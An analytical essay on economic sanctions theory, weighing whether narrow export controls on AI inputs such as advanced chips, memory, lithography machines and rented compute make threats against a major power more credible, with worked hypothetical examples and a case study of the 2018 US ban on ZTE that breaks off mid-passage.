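# Narrow technology sanctions and the cost of threatening a major power

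## Why threats of broad sanctions against a major power are hard to believe

Economic sanctions are restrictions that governments place on trade, finance or aid for a political purpose. The sender is the state that threatens or imposes them, and the target is the state or firm whose behaviour the sender wants to change. When the UN Security Council voted in August 1990 to cut off trade with Iraq over its invasion of Kuwait, the countries that took part were the senders and Iraq was the target. That was a broad measure, which restricts most or all trade or finance with the target. A narrow measure restricts only a few named products, services or buyers. Narrow measures on technology are mostly export controls, which forbid selling a listed item to certain buyers or places without a government licence.

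Broad sanctions can do enormous damage and still fail. The political scientist Daniel Drezner recounts in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that Iraq lost about half of its pre-war national product but gave up no Kuwaiti territory until an army drove it out.

A country the size of China trades heavily with the states that might sanction it, so stopping all trade would hurt them too, and the Chinese government knows this. A threat is credible when the target expects the sender to carry it out because doing so would benefit the sender more than it would hurt it. A threat to withhold a loan from a small ally usually meets this test, but a threat to stop all trade with China may well not, in which case it hardly matters how much damage the stoppage would do.

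### Coercion and denial

Governments impose sanctions for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is coercion, which means harming the target, or threatening to, so that it changes its behaviour. In 1991 the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel and demanded a freeze on new settlements in the occupied territories. Yitzhak Shamir's government refused and lost the election of June 1992. The next government agreed to the freeze that August and got the guarantees.

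Denial means withholding what a target needs to do something, so that it cannot do it whatever it decides. CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, worked this way. In the interview *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool*, Drezner (2024) puts the American-led chip controls on China in the same category, as sanctions with no real demand attached.

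Coercion and denial call for different sanction designs. Drezner's lecture slides *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions* (2026) pair coercion by financial sanctions with clear demands and as much economic pain as possible. They pair denial with no demands, pain that the sender can sustain for years, and cooperation from other suppliers. Coercion requires the target to believe that the sender will carry out the threat and that it will lift the sanction once the target complies. Denial requires neither belief, because it does not depend on the target's choice. It does require that the target be unable to get the sanctioned goods elsewhere.

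### What a sanction costs the sender

Sender cost is the total harm a sanction does to the side imposing it. It consists of lost sales, losses of allies, retaliation, and markets lost for good.

Lost sales are the most obvious cost to a country that imposes sanctions, but people often overstate them. The United States embargoed grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and one study put the damage at $7 billion. Drezner (1998), in *Serious About Sanctions*, replied that American grain exports rose 37 percent in the following fiscal year, because farmers sold to China, Mexico and other markets that rival exporters had left in order to supply the Soviets. Using the same correction, he reduced an estimate of the exports lost each year to all American sanctions from $15 to 19 billion to $3 to 4 billion. The correction works for grain because grain has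 many buyers, but it would work much less well for a seller that lost its largest customer for everything at once.

Allies can lose money when a sanction needs their help, such as when a Dutch firm gives up Chinese orders at Washington's request. The target can also retaliate, for instance by withholding minerals that the sender's factories need.

The permanent loss of markets is the hardest cost to measure. After the grain embargo ended, the Soviet Union kept buying most of its imported food from other countries, which suggests that buyers who are cut off do not return. But Drezner also notes that the research behind the $15 to 19 billion figure found no significant drop in trade in the year after sanctions ended. Even if a sender keeps its sales for a while, it can still lose leverage. *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox* (Hillebrand and Bervoets, 2013) found that Russian sanctions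 on former Soviet states worked considerably less well in the 2000s than in the 1990s, and tentatively suggested that the earlier pressure had pushed those states to find other trading partners and energy sources.

Trade figures give a rough first estimate of what a general stoppage of trade between the United States and China would cost each side. In 2024, the last year before the 2025 tariff war, American firms sold about $143 billion of goods to China and bought about $439 billion from it. Those sales equaled about 0.5 percent of American output and 2.3 percent of Chinese output. The estimate assumes that all goods trade stops, that no exporter finds another buyer, and that nothing else in either economy changes. It suggests that the United States could withstand a stoppage better than China.

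The last assumption is the weak one. Americans would also lose $439 billion of imports, including parts and materials that factories cannot quickly replace, and a break of that size would affect other countries too. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated much larger first-year losses of 6.7 percent of output for the United States and 16.7 percent for China. Its scenario was a war over Taiwan, in which trade between China and the American side largely breaks down, the world loses Taiwan's chips and financial markets fall. Because this involves more than a trade stoppage, the figures are best read as an upper end. Although China loses more in both estimates, an American president would still have to choose a loss of several percent of national output, which would be a severe recession.

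The United States and China came close to a trial of broad sanctions in April 2025, and within about a month each had learned the cost to its own economy. The United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent and China responded with 125 percent, rates high enough to make much of the trade unprofitable. Within days Washington exempted smartphones and computers from most of the increase. On 12 May the two governments agreed to cut their rates by 115 percentage points, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the tariffs had amounted to an embargo, which neither side wanted.

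Even against Russia, a smaller economy, the sanctioning countries held back from the most painful measure. Drezner points out that their oil sanctions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine never aimed to take Russian oil off the market, because a price spike would have increased inflation at home. They capped the price instead, with modest results.

### Drezner's model

Drezner's conflict expectations model is meant to explain why states threaten costly sanctions at all and why some cheap ones work so well. He first set it out in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) and then at book length in *The Sanctions Paradox*.

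The game has three moves. The sender decides whether to make a demand and back it with a threat of sanctions. The target then concedes or stands firm. If it stands firm, the sender either backs down or imposes the sanctions. Imposing them leads to deadlock, in which trade stops, neither side has conceded, and both suffer losses. Each side works backwards from that last move. The target asks whether the sender would prefer deadlock to backing down. If so, the target compares what it would lose from deadlock with what it would lose by conceding.

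Drezner adds to this ordinary bargaining the idea that both sides also look ahead to their next dispute. If they expect to clash often, each cares about relative gains, because whatever strengthens the other side now weakens its own position in later disputes. Each also cares about its reputation, because giving way once invites further demands.

An example simpler than Drezner's own algebra shows the implications. Suppose that in a deadlock the target would lose 10 units and the sender would lose 2. Suppose also that each side counts a fraction of the other's loss as its own gain, 0.1 if they are friends and 0.9 if they are rivals.

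- The sender's value for deadlock is the weight times 10, minus 2. Between friends that is −1, so the sender drops the matter and makes no threat. Between rivals it is +7, and the sender is content to let the sanctions run.
- For the target, a concession of size x costs x plus the weight times x, because the sender has gained by it. Holding out costs 10, less the weight times 2. Between rivals the target will therefore concede at most 8.2 ÷ 1.9, or about 4.3. Between friends it would go as high as 9.8 ÷ 1.1, or about 8.9.

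Rivalry makes the sender more willing to impose sanctions and the target less willing to give in, so sanctions are most common where they achieve least. This is the paradox in the book's title. A sender that expects few conflicts can gain a lot, but it threatens only when the target's cost is large and its own is minimal (below 1 in the example).

Drezner's predictions depend on the gap between the two sides' costs. When the gap is large, he expects a target to make significant concessions if it foresees little conflict and moderate ones if it foresees a lot. When the gap is small, he expects friends not to attempt coercion and rivals to attempt it for minor concessions.

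Under that scheme, a threat to stop all trade with another major power is hard to believe even between rivals. If the sender's cost in the example rises from 2 to 10, its value for deadlock becomes 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Even a bitter rival would then rather back down, and a target that can do the same calculation has no reason to concede. The gap between the two sides' costs therefore matters as much as the damage to the target. Narrow measures could make a threat more credible if they reduce the sender's cost faster than the target's.

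### How well the model has done

Drezner tested the model statistically on a well-known dataset of 116 sanctions episodes from 1914 to 1990, compiled by the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. The 1998 article reports that the results strongly support the model. In the chapter *Statistical tests* (1999), however, Drezner quotes the compilers' admission that they probably missed sanctions that major powers imposed quietly and for modest ends. This gap matters because the model predicts success in cases of quiet pressure on friends.

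His second test used Russia. In *Evaluating the evidence* (1999), he counted thirty-nine Russian attempts to coerce the fourteen other former Soviet states in their first five years of independence, over issues such as military bases and the treatment of ethnic Russians. According to Hillebrand and Bervoets, the model explained those cases quite well. When they applied it to the 2000s, it still helped but predicted less accurately.

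The most serious challenge comes from a larger data set. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) studied 842 cases from 1971 to 2000, including threats that the sender never had to carry out. They tested eighteen factors that earlier scholars had thought important by running a regression on every possible combination of them, 262,143 in all. The results held up for two factors, severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution. Alliance or rivalry between the two sides and the sender's own costs had no systematic effect on success.

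This evidence counts against Drezner's argument, but less than it seems to. His argument about sender cost is mostly about which threats governments make. If they seldom threaten sanctions they cannot afford, those threats will be missing from the data, and cost will show little effect among the rest. The finding on rivalry is harder to explain this way, because his model predicts smaller concessions between rivals once a threat has been made.

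Bapat and colleagues found that threats to restrict exports, which include threats to withhold technology, succeeded less often than other threats. The result was statistically significant in only about half of their models, but the effect was in the same direction in all of them.

Estimates of how often sanctions work vary, and Drezner puts the usual range between one in four and two in five. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40 successes claimed by Hufbauer and his colleagues, and attributed eighteen of the others to the direct or indirect use of force. Both counts rely mainly on sanctions that senders actually imposed. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Drezner argues that this misses most of the successes, because a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason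 to concede before they begin. If he is right, most successful coercion happens through threats, which makes their credibility the thing to study.

### Major powers as targets

The record of threats against China is discouraging. In 1993 President Clinton made China's normal tariff treatment, which covered all of its exports to the United States, conditional on progress in human rights. A year later he renewed it and dropped the condition, although China had made little progress. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, still called American economic leverage over Beijing modest and urged the United States to make its threats more credible.

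China has also had trouble making its threats against the United States believable, even small ones. *Just Do It* (2024), a study of Chinese sanctions, records that Beijing threatened American arms companies over weapons sales to Taiwan in 2010, 2015, 2019 and 2020 but did not carry out those threats. So limiting a threat to a few targets is not enough to make it believable.

Drezner's slides give further reasons for caution with great powers, which are the most able and willing to resist and can impose countersanctions. The slides also cite the American embargo on Japan in 1941, the year Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

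*The Sanctions Paradox* discusses at length the work of David Baldwin, who held that a costly sanction can be worth choosing because it is costly. A bluffing government would not accept the cost, so accepting it shows resolve. A sender that picks the cheapest available measure may therefore be showing the target how little it is prepared to lose. This is a fair point about costs the sender has already accepted, but a future cost that it can still avoid by backing down makes its threat less credible.

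### The inputs to AI

Artificial intelligence is a natural place to look for narrower threats, because building frontier AI requires a few products that very few firms can make. The main ones either provide compute, which is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models, or are used to produce it.

| Input | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Carry out the vast number of calculations in training and running a model | Nvidia (US) is the leading designer, with AMD and Google behind it; TSMC (Taiwan) manufactures most of their chips. Huawei leads in China |
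| High-bandwidth memory | Sits in stacks next to the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Lithography machines | Print circuit patterns on silicon with light | ASML (Netherlands) for the most advanced, extreme-ultraviolet type; ASML, Nikon and Canon (Japan) for older types |
| Chip design software | Lays out and checks circuits with billions of transistors | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned, based in the US) |
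| Rented compute | Gives a customer the use of chips in someone else's data centre, over the internet | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle (US); Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in China |

People call an input a chokepoint when very few suppliers can provide it and it is hard to replace quickly. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States also banned exports of superphosphoric acid to it, and Drezner cites that ban as a case where the United States held a near monopoly on the world market. It had no such hold over grain, which Argentina was ready to sell. The two goods differed in how far they allowed substitution, the target's replacement of a restricted input by home production, other suppliers or different methods. Target cost is the target's loss while the sanction is in force, after it has found what replacements it can. Whether denial can work also depends on substitution.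 Drezner thinks that it rarely can, but makes a partial exception for goods with monopoly suppliers.

The inputs in the table differ widely by that test. Only one company makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, while a customer turned away by one American cloud firm can try another, or a Chinese one, unless governments act together. The United States also doesn't control all of these inputs. Memory comes mostly from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan, so an American threat to withhold either depends on governments that would bear much of the cost.

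The inputs also differ in how much control the sender keeps once the buyer has them. Chips work for years, so a ban on new sales leaves the buyer with its existing stock. A lithography machine also keeps working, but it needs spare parts and servicing. Rented compute stays in the owner's data centre, and the owner can switch it off the same day.

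## The argument for narrow measures and the two main objections

The case for threatening to withhold a few AI inputs, instead of all trade, rests on four premises:

1. A narrow measure costs the sender little, because it leaves most trade alone.
2. A government will carry out a threat if it expects to gain more than the measure costs it.
3. The target can work this out, so it believes the threat.
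4. The target would lose more from the measure than it gains from the conduct the sender wants to stop.

If all four premises are true, the target holds back and the sender never has to impose the sanctions. But leaving most trade alone, which makes premise 1 true, also limits the harm to the target and so makes premise 4 harder to satisfy.

### The two conditions

The sender carries out its threat if

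p × V > C_S

Here V is what the sender gains if the target gives in, p is the chance that the measure will bring this about, and C_S is sender cost. The target holds back if

q × C_T > B

C_T is the cost to the target, B is the target's gain from the disputed conduct, and q is the target's estimate of the chance that the sender will impose the measure.

The two conditions are connected through q. The target can estimate fairly well from trade figures what a measure would cost the sender, but it can only guess how much the sender cares about the dispute. Dividing C_S by p gives the lowest V at which the sender would act, and q is the target's estimate of the chance that the real V is higher.

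The sender has to judge p after the target has ignored the threat. By then the odds are worse than at the start, because stubborn targets are more likely to hold out, as Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) explain in *Talking to the Hand*.

### An invented example

The numbers below are hypothetical and in arbitrary units. The sender would gain 50 from success (V = 50) and can threaten either an embargo on all trade or a narrow ban on a few inputs.

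| | Embargo | Narrow ban |
|---|---|---|
| Sender cost (C_S) | 100 | 3 |
| Target cost (C_T) | 200 | 20 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sender's expected gain (p × V) | 30 | 5 |
| Worth imposing? | No | Yes |
| Chance the target gives to its being imposed (q) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Target's expected loss (q × C_T) | 10 | 18 |

The embargo is six times as likely to work as the narrow ban, but the sender would lose 100 for an expected gain of 30. It would make sense only for a sender that valued success at more than 167, and the target thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the sender values it that highly. The narrow ban makes sense for any sender that values success at more than 30, which the target thinks is 90 percent likely.

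Now suppose the disputed conduct is worth 15 to the target. The threat of a narrow ban deters the target because the expected loss of 18 is more than 15. The threat of an embargo does not, because the expected loss is only 10, even though an embargo would do ten times as much damage.

If the conduct is worth 40 to the target, neither threat deters it. The target does not believe the embargo threat, though it would be deterred if it thought the chance of an embargo was just over 20 percent. The ban is too small to deter the target, which would lose only 20 even if it were certain the ban would be imposed.

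Retaliation can undermine the narrow threat. The ban costs the sender 3 and has an expected gain of 5, so any retaliation that costs the sender more than 2 makes the ban not worth imposing. If retaliation costs 5, for example, the sender's total cost rises to 8, and it would have to value success at more than 80 to act, when it actually values it at 50. A target that knows this has no reason to fear the ban. A less well informed target would still go ahead with conduct worth 15 unless it thought the sender was at least 75 percent likely to act. A narrow measure is therefore a much weaker threat against a state that can retaliate through a chokepoint of its own.

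In the example, the embargo costs the target 2 units for each unit it costs the sender, and the ban costs the target nearly 7. Economists have estimated this ratio with real data for the export bans on Russia. Retaliation reduces the ban's ratio to 2.5. Drezner's 1999 model depends instead on the gap between the target's cost and the sender's, which is 100 under the embargo and 17 under the ban. A measure can therefore have a better ratio but a smaller gap, and a sender that looks only at the ratio may choose a measure too weak for its demand.

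The target's condition also assumes that the sender will leave a compliant target alone. Suppose the target thinks there is an even chance that the sender will impose the ban even if it complies, perhaps because the sender wants to slow the target's industry. Misbehaving then raises the chance of a ban only from 0.5 to 0.9. The extra expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8, which no longer deters conduct worth 15. A sender runs into this problem when it uses the same ban for both denial and coercion.

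### Whether cheaper threats succeed more often

Morgan and Kobayashi tested the link between sender cost and success on 625 threats of sanctions made between 1945 and 2005. Targets gave in at least partly to 134 of them, or 21 percent. Threats succeeded less often when the sender's expected costs were classed as major or severe rather than minor, as the argument for narrow measures predicts.

After they added other factors, such as trade dependence, alliances and the clarity of the demand, the result was no longer statistically significant. They count this as a failure of the prediction, and Bapat and colleagues had also found no systematic effect of sender cost. But the estimated effect hardly changed. It became less precise, at least partly because the fuller test covered only 434 threats. The test therefore offers weak support for the prediction and no strong evidence against it. A three-level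 scale may also put a chip ban and a trivial aid cut in the same class.

Morgan and Kobayashi also found that threats succeeded less often when the dispute concerned the sender's security. Their model predicts the opposite, because a sender that cares more should be easier to believe. This is possibly because security disputes usually matter a lot to the target too, so both B and V are high.

When the target resisted, senders imposed the sanctions in 285 of 491 cases, or 58 percent. That rate is well below the 90 percent in the example, although it covers threats of every size.

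Their explanation for the results is more useful here than the results themselves. In most models, a sanction causes losses until the sender lifts it. They argue that in practice firms find new suppliers and customers, or close, and that the main loss is the cost of this adjustment. Once a country's firms have adjusted, its government has little to gain from conceding.

Suppose that 16 of the 20 units of loss from the narrow ban in the example fall on the target at once and cannot be recovered. Before the ban, the target expects to lose 18 if it goes ahead with conduct worth 15 to it, so it holds back. Once the ban is in place, conceding would save it only 4, so it does not concede. The sender can foresee this and has little reason to accept even a loss of 3 to impose the ban, which makes the threat less credible. The best inputs to threaten to withhold are therefore those whose absence keeps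 hurting the target and whose return would bring relief.

They also point out that a ban imposes almost no adjustment cost unless the government can investigate and prosecute firms that break it. So the cost to the target depends on enforcement as well as on which goods are listed, and the target may hold out for a while to see how seriously the ban is enforced.

### The objection that cheap threats show little resolve

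According to Premise 3, a low sender cost is a reason to believe a threat. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain takes nearly the opposite view in *Cheap Threats* (2016), her book on American military threats. Like David Baldwin, she holds that accepting a cost shows resolve. Anyone can make a threat that costs nothing and carries no risk, so the target learns nothing from it.

She argues that the United States made its threats uninformative in this way. Towards the end of the Cold War, it began to reduce the cost of using force through a volunteer army, contractors, precision air power, drones, help from allies, and borrowing instead of taxes. In a standard dataset of international crises, she found that American threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards.

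The political scientist Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, doubts both the evidence and the conclusion. The percentages come from 19 cases, eleven from the Cold War and eight from later. With so few, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. He also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

- Historians have no evidence that a supposed American nuclear ultimatum of May 1953 ever reached Chinese officials.
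- In 1970 the US Navy went to the Mediterranean to deter the Soviet Union. Mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrian tanks that had entered Jordan.
- The bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in 1972 led to an agreement almost identical to one that North Vietnam had already accepted.

Without these three, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 percent, almost the same as the later rate. He calls the three cases ambiguous and doesn't insist that they were failures, but a difference that depends on them is weak evidence.

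His other reply is that targets doubted the United States would go beyond bombing. If using force really required little sacrifice from the United States, an opponent would have no reason to expect it to hold back. Chamberlain's own case studies describe Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi as expecting some American bombing. They did not expect a long ground war, and in 2011 President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya. In Sechser's view, bombing was a credible threat, but it failed because a ground war would still have required too much sacrifice. He adds that a government that takes great care to avoid losses may be showing its opponents how much those losses worry it.

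The same distinction applies to technology bans, as the invented numbers show. Suppose the target thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the sender is determined enough to move from the narrow ban to a full embargo. Determined and cautious senders would both accept a loss of 3 to impose the ban, so the target learns nothing from it about which kind it faces, and its estimate stays at 5 percent. Chamberlain is right on this point. But the ban is still 90 percent credible, because both kinds of sender would impose it.

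The target loses 18 from the ban and has a 5 percent chance of losing a further 180 from an embargo, so its expected loss is 27. Deterring conduct worth 40 to the target would require a chance of escalation above 12 percent. If the target concludes from the sender's preference for a cheap measure that nothing worse will follow, its expected loss falls back to 18.

An export ban can work without a second step if the loss it causes is large enough. Air strikes, by contrast, seldom force a stubborn government to give in unless troops may follow, so doubts about the troops undermine the whole threat. An export ban can also last longer than any air campaign. CoCom restricted exports to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years. The cheap-signal objection therefore doesn't refute the case for narrow threats, but it does mean that the sender should count only on the damage the narrow measure itself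 can do.

### The objection that small losses change little

That damage may be too small. *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (Drezner, 2011) reviewed the record of targeted or "smart" sanctions, which are meant to hurt a government's leaders and their main supporters while sparing the public. The supporters are then supposed to press the leaders to concede. The usual forms are travel bans, asset freezes, arms embargoes, and limits on finance or luxury goods. Governments turned to smart sanctions after the embargo on Iraq contributed to the deaths of many children.

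These measures fit the first part of the argument for narrow sanctions very well. They interrupt little trade, so a sender can maintain them indefinitely at minimal cost. Yet Drezner concludes that they are no better than broad sanctions at winning concessions and in many ways worse. One study he cites found that arms embargoes changed the target's behaviour less than 8 percent of the time, while governments grew more satisfied with them. That suggests senders value being seen to act whether or not they win concessions, which makes it easy to believe in a cheap sanction even when it doesn't work.

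He calls the assessment preliminary, and some of his evidence points the other way. Financial sanctions did better than trade sanctions in older data, though most of those cases were cuts in foreign aid made before 1990. But the finding fits the larger body of research, where severe cost to the target is one of the few reliable predictors of success.

The most systematic data on targeted sanctions concern the United Nations. All new Security Council sanctions since 1994 have been targeted, although the Council's older embargo on Iraq lasted until 2003. According to *Targeted Sanctions*, from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, the main database covers every case from 1991 to 2014 and divides 23 country regimes into 63 episodes. A new episode usually begins when the Council changes the type, target or purpose of the sanctions.

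The Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), which produced the data, scored each episode separately for coercing, constraining and signalling. Constraining means making the conduct harder or more expensive, which is close to denial. Signalling means stating an international norm and stigmatising the target for breaking it. For each purpose, coders scored the outcome from 1 to 5 and the UN sanctions' contribution to it from 0 to 5. An episode counted as a success only if the outcome scored at least 4 and the contribution at least 3. A contribution of 3 was "modest", meaning that sanctions reinforced other measures. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report the resulting success rates in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*

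| Purpose | Lowest outcome that could count as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coercing | The target met most of the Council's objectives, or came close to their core purpose | 10 percent |
| Constraining | The target's costs rose, with minor changes of strategy or signs of difficulty | 27 percent |
| Signalling | The Council stated the norm and the target suffered strong stigma | 27 percent |

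These figures replace the higher rates of 13, 42 and 43 percent in an early analysis, the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012).

In the table, constraint succeeds nearly three times as often as coercion, but the coders also set a higher bar for coercion. Raising a rebel group's costs and forcing a small change of plan could count as successful constraint, while "significant concessions" were only a mixed result for coercion, however large the UN's part in winning them. But the coders were lenient about causes, since sanctions needed only to have reinforced other measures. Even so, coercion's success rate was only 10 percent, and anyone who expects cheap measures to change a government's policy has to explain why it was so low.

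### What the UN record leaves out

*UN Sanctions and the Prevention of Conflict* (Brubaker and Dörfler, 2017) counts UN arms embargoes in 21 cases, asset freezes in 16, travel bans in 15 and commodity bans in 8. The commodity bans covered goods such as diamonds, timber and charcoal, which armed groups sold to pay for their wars. None of these measures withheld an industrial input that only a few firms can make. Arms embargoes are similar in form, but many of the regions under embargo were already full of weapons, and fighters could smuggle or capture more.

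The targets were very different too. According to the United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017), nearly 60 percent of cases dealt mainly with armed conflict. Force or the threat of it accompanied UN sanctions in 62 percent of cases, and sanctions by individual states or regional bodies accompanied them in 90 percent. No permanent member of the Security Council appears among the targets, because each can veto sanctions against itself. A rebel leader who may die if he gives in has reasons to resist that a chip company or a trade ministry does not, but a major power has more means of resisting. The UN figures therefore give little idea, either way, of how well a technology ban would work against a major power.

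Some evidence suggests that the choice of good matters. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium found in its early analysis that arms embargoes were among the least effective measures when the UN used them alone, while bans on commodities, especially diamonds, appeared to be highly effective. In Angola, an arms embargo together with a ban on the diamonds that financed the rebel group UNITA helped to shift the war in the government's favour. But UNITA sought peace after its leader, Jonas Savimbi, was killed, so the sanctions were not the only cause. In Somalia, a ban reduced charcoal exports, but the armed group al-Shabaab replaced the lost income by taxing charcoal traders and the trade in farm goods. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only eight commodity cases and most of them concern the target's income rather than its supplies.

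Some cases in Drezner's review are closer to a chokepoint. International banks needed access to American markets, so a warning from the US Treasury was often enough to make them drop customers linked to terrorism. Similar pressure persuaded governments to tighten weak rules on money laundering. But when the United States tried to use access to its capital markets against firms and governments in Sudan, Russia and China, all of them found other finance at little cost. Financial sanctions on Iran and North Korea hurt both economies without winning concessions. The only economic pressure that seemed to move either country was China's cut in fuel oil supplies to North Korea after its first nuclear test. That cut covered a single product, which North Korea could get from few other places. The successes involved either modest demands or goods and services that were hard to replace.

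Another concern is that the volume of trade is small. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about one in three sanctions succeeded in a different database, which covers almost 200 cases of all kinds. The rate rose to almost half when trade between the sender and the target had been worth more than 10 percent of the target's output. American goods trade with China in 2024, imports and exports combined, was only about 3 percent of Chinese output, and advanced chips are a small part of that. By this measure, a chip ban should have little effect.

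But trade value is a poor guide to the importance of an input that a whole industry depends on. A lithography machine is a minor item in a country's imports, but a factory cannot make advanced chips without one. Biersteker and van Bergeijk themselves note that embargoes have more impact when the target cannot replace the product, though their figures measure only the amount of trade. If they are right, premise 4 depends more on how long the target takes to replace the product than on how much trade the sender stops.

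Time usually favours the target. About 40 percent of the successes in their data came within the first year of sanctions, while about 60 percent of the failures lasted more than three years. They also find that sanctions hurt most when they are unexpected, because a warning gives the target time to stockpile and find other suppliers. This is a problem for a strategy of threats, since a threat is a warning. In the invented example, a stockpile that reduced target cost from 20 to 15 would lower the expected loss to 13.5, so the ban would no longer deter conduct worth 15.

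## Two early cut-offs of a few inputs: ZTE in 2018 and South Korea in 2019

In April 2018 the United States stopped American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and within four weeks ZTE had halted most of its business. In July 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of three materials that South Korean chipmakers need, but the chipmakers kept producing. Both governments picked inputs that looked hard to replace, and neither risked much in lost sales. ZTE accepted harsh terms in under two months, while South Korea held out for most of four years.

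### ZTE's settlement and how it broke it

ZTE was China's second-largest telecommunications company. Between 2010 and 2016 it supplied Iran with networks built on American equipment and software, which the US embargo forbade, and won contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It also sent controlled goods to North Korea 283 times. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2017), in *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty*, described a cover-up that continued while investigators questioned the company. A team of 13 employees destroyed records of the Iranian business and deleted its own emails every night. Each member agreed to pay ZTE 1 million yuan, about $150,000, if they revealed what the team did.

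In March 2017 ZTE admitted the offences and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which it had to pay $892 million. The department suspended the other $300 million for seven years, along with a denial order. A denial order bars a firm from any transaction covered by US export rules and bars everyone else from dealing with it in those transactions. The settlement put ZTE under a written threat with clear conditions, because the department could activate both the suspended penalty and the order if ZTE broke the terms or committed new violations.

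ZTE broke the terms of its settlement over a minor matter. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, it had told the US government that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. In February 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, asked for details. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the letters of reprimand. It had also paid all but one of these employees their 2016 bonuses.

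ZTE argued that it could not have lied on purpose, asking why it would risk $300 million and a listing that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid reprimanding some staff and cutting their pay. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied, in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, that ZTE had taken unwise risks throughout the investigation, and that another $300 million was unlikely to make it truthful when paying $892 million had not. On 15 April 2018 the bureau activated the denial order for seven years.

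ZTE's conduct looks like a failure of the argument for narrow threats. Wilbur Ross, the Commerce Secretary, later called ZTE a $17 billion company. Even if paying the bonuses had been worth $10 million to ZTE, a 1 in 1,700 chance of losing the whole business should have deterred it.

ZTE's managers may have thought that nobody would ever ask for the paperwork. The decision also may not have been based on ZTE's interest as a firm, because the people due to lose their bonuses were different from the shareholders who stood to lose the company. In either case, a heavier penalty would have made little difference, but closer inspection might have.

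### Three months without American parts

ZTE could not replace the American technology it had lost. Lightwave's *What's next for ZTE, and optical suppliers, after ban?* reported that only American firms made certain optical switching modules and tunable lasers. American firms were also the only source of some of ZTE's software, several kinds of processor, and the Qualcomm chips in its phones. For some other devices, the only alternative suppliers were in Japan, and it was unclear whether they would sell to ZTE. On 9 May the company told investors that its main operations had ceased (Meyer 2018, *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*).

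The ban hurt a few small American suppliers badly and most others very little. Acacia Communications, which makes optical networking parts in Massachusetts, got about a third of its revenue from ZTE. Bloomberg's *Optical Stocks Tumble as Customer ZTE Runs Afoul of U.S. Govt* (2018) reports that Acacia's shares fell by as much as 35 percent on the news, and that shares in Oclaro, which got 18 percent of its sales from ZTE, fell by as much as 18 percent. Acacia's second-quarter revenue fell 18 percent from a year earlier, to $65 million, and it lost $3.2 million. The Worcester Business Journal's *Acacia expecting normal Q3 operations with ZTE back* attributes the firm's poor year to the ban, but its figures imply that revenue fell more in the first quarter, before the ban began. By August Acacia's shares had regained most of their loss.

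Qualcomm had more at stake in dollars but depended on ZTE much less. Bloomberg's *ZTE's U.S. Pain Isn't Worth a $1 Billion Overreaction* (2018) estimated Qualcomm's yearly sales to ZTE at about $296 million, or $505 million if it was ZTE's largest supplier. Either figure was less than a tenth of Qualcomm's revenue.

The greater harm came from Beijing's response. The Chinese government treated the ban as a trade matter, although the department had said in *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) that it had nothing to do with trade policy. China held up its review of Qualcomm's plan to buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP. It also made ZTE a condition for continuing trade talks, according to people briefed on the talks, in a Reuters report cited by Asia Times' *After ZTE tweet, hardliners warn Trump against China trade deal* (2018).

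On 13 May President Trump wrote on Twitter that he was working with President Xi Jinping to save ZTE because too many Chinese jobs were at risk. Critics in both parties objected, and the next day he gave other reasons: ZTE bought many parts from American companies, a larger trade deal was under negotiation, and he had a personal relationship with Xi. Analysts interviewed by the Los Angeles Times (2018) also pointed to pressure from American farmers, who were finding it harder to sell to China. Some suspected that Trump wanted Beijing's help before his June meeting with North Korean leader Kim Jong Un.

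When Trump relented, Beijing offered to restart its review of the NXP purchase, but it never approved the deal. Qualcomm abandoned the purchase in July and paid NXP a $2 billion fee. A wider trade war had begun by then, so ZTE may not have been the reason, but the fee was about four times the higher estimate of Qualcomm's yearly sales to ZTE. In the previous section's invented example, a little retaliation was enough to make an inexpensive ban not worth imposing. Something similar seems to have happened here, since the lost sales of parts were affordable but a failed trade deal would have cost far more.

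ZTE settled on 7 June, and the department lifted the ban on 13 July, as soon as ZTE had put the last of the money in escrow. The terms, which the department set out in *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), were much harsher than those of 2017:

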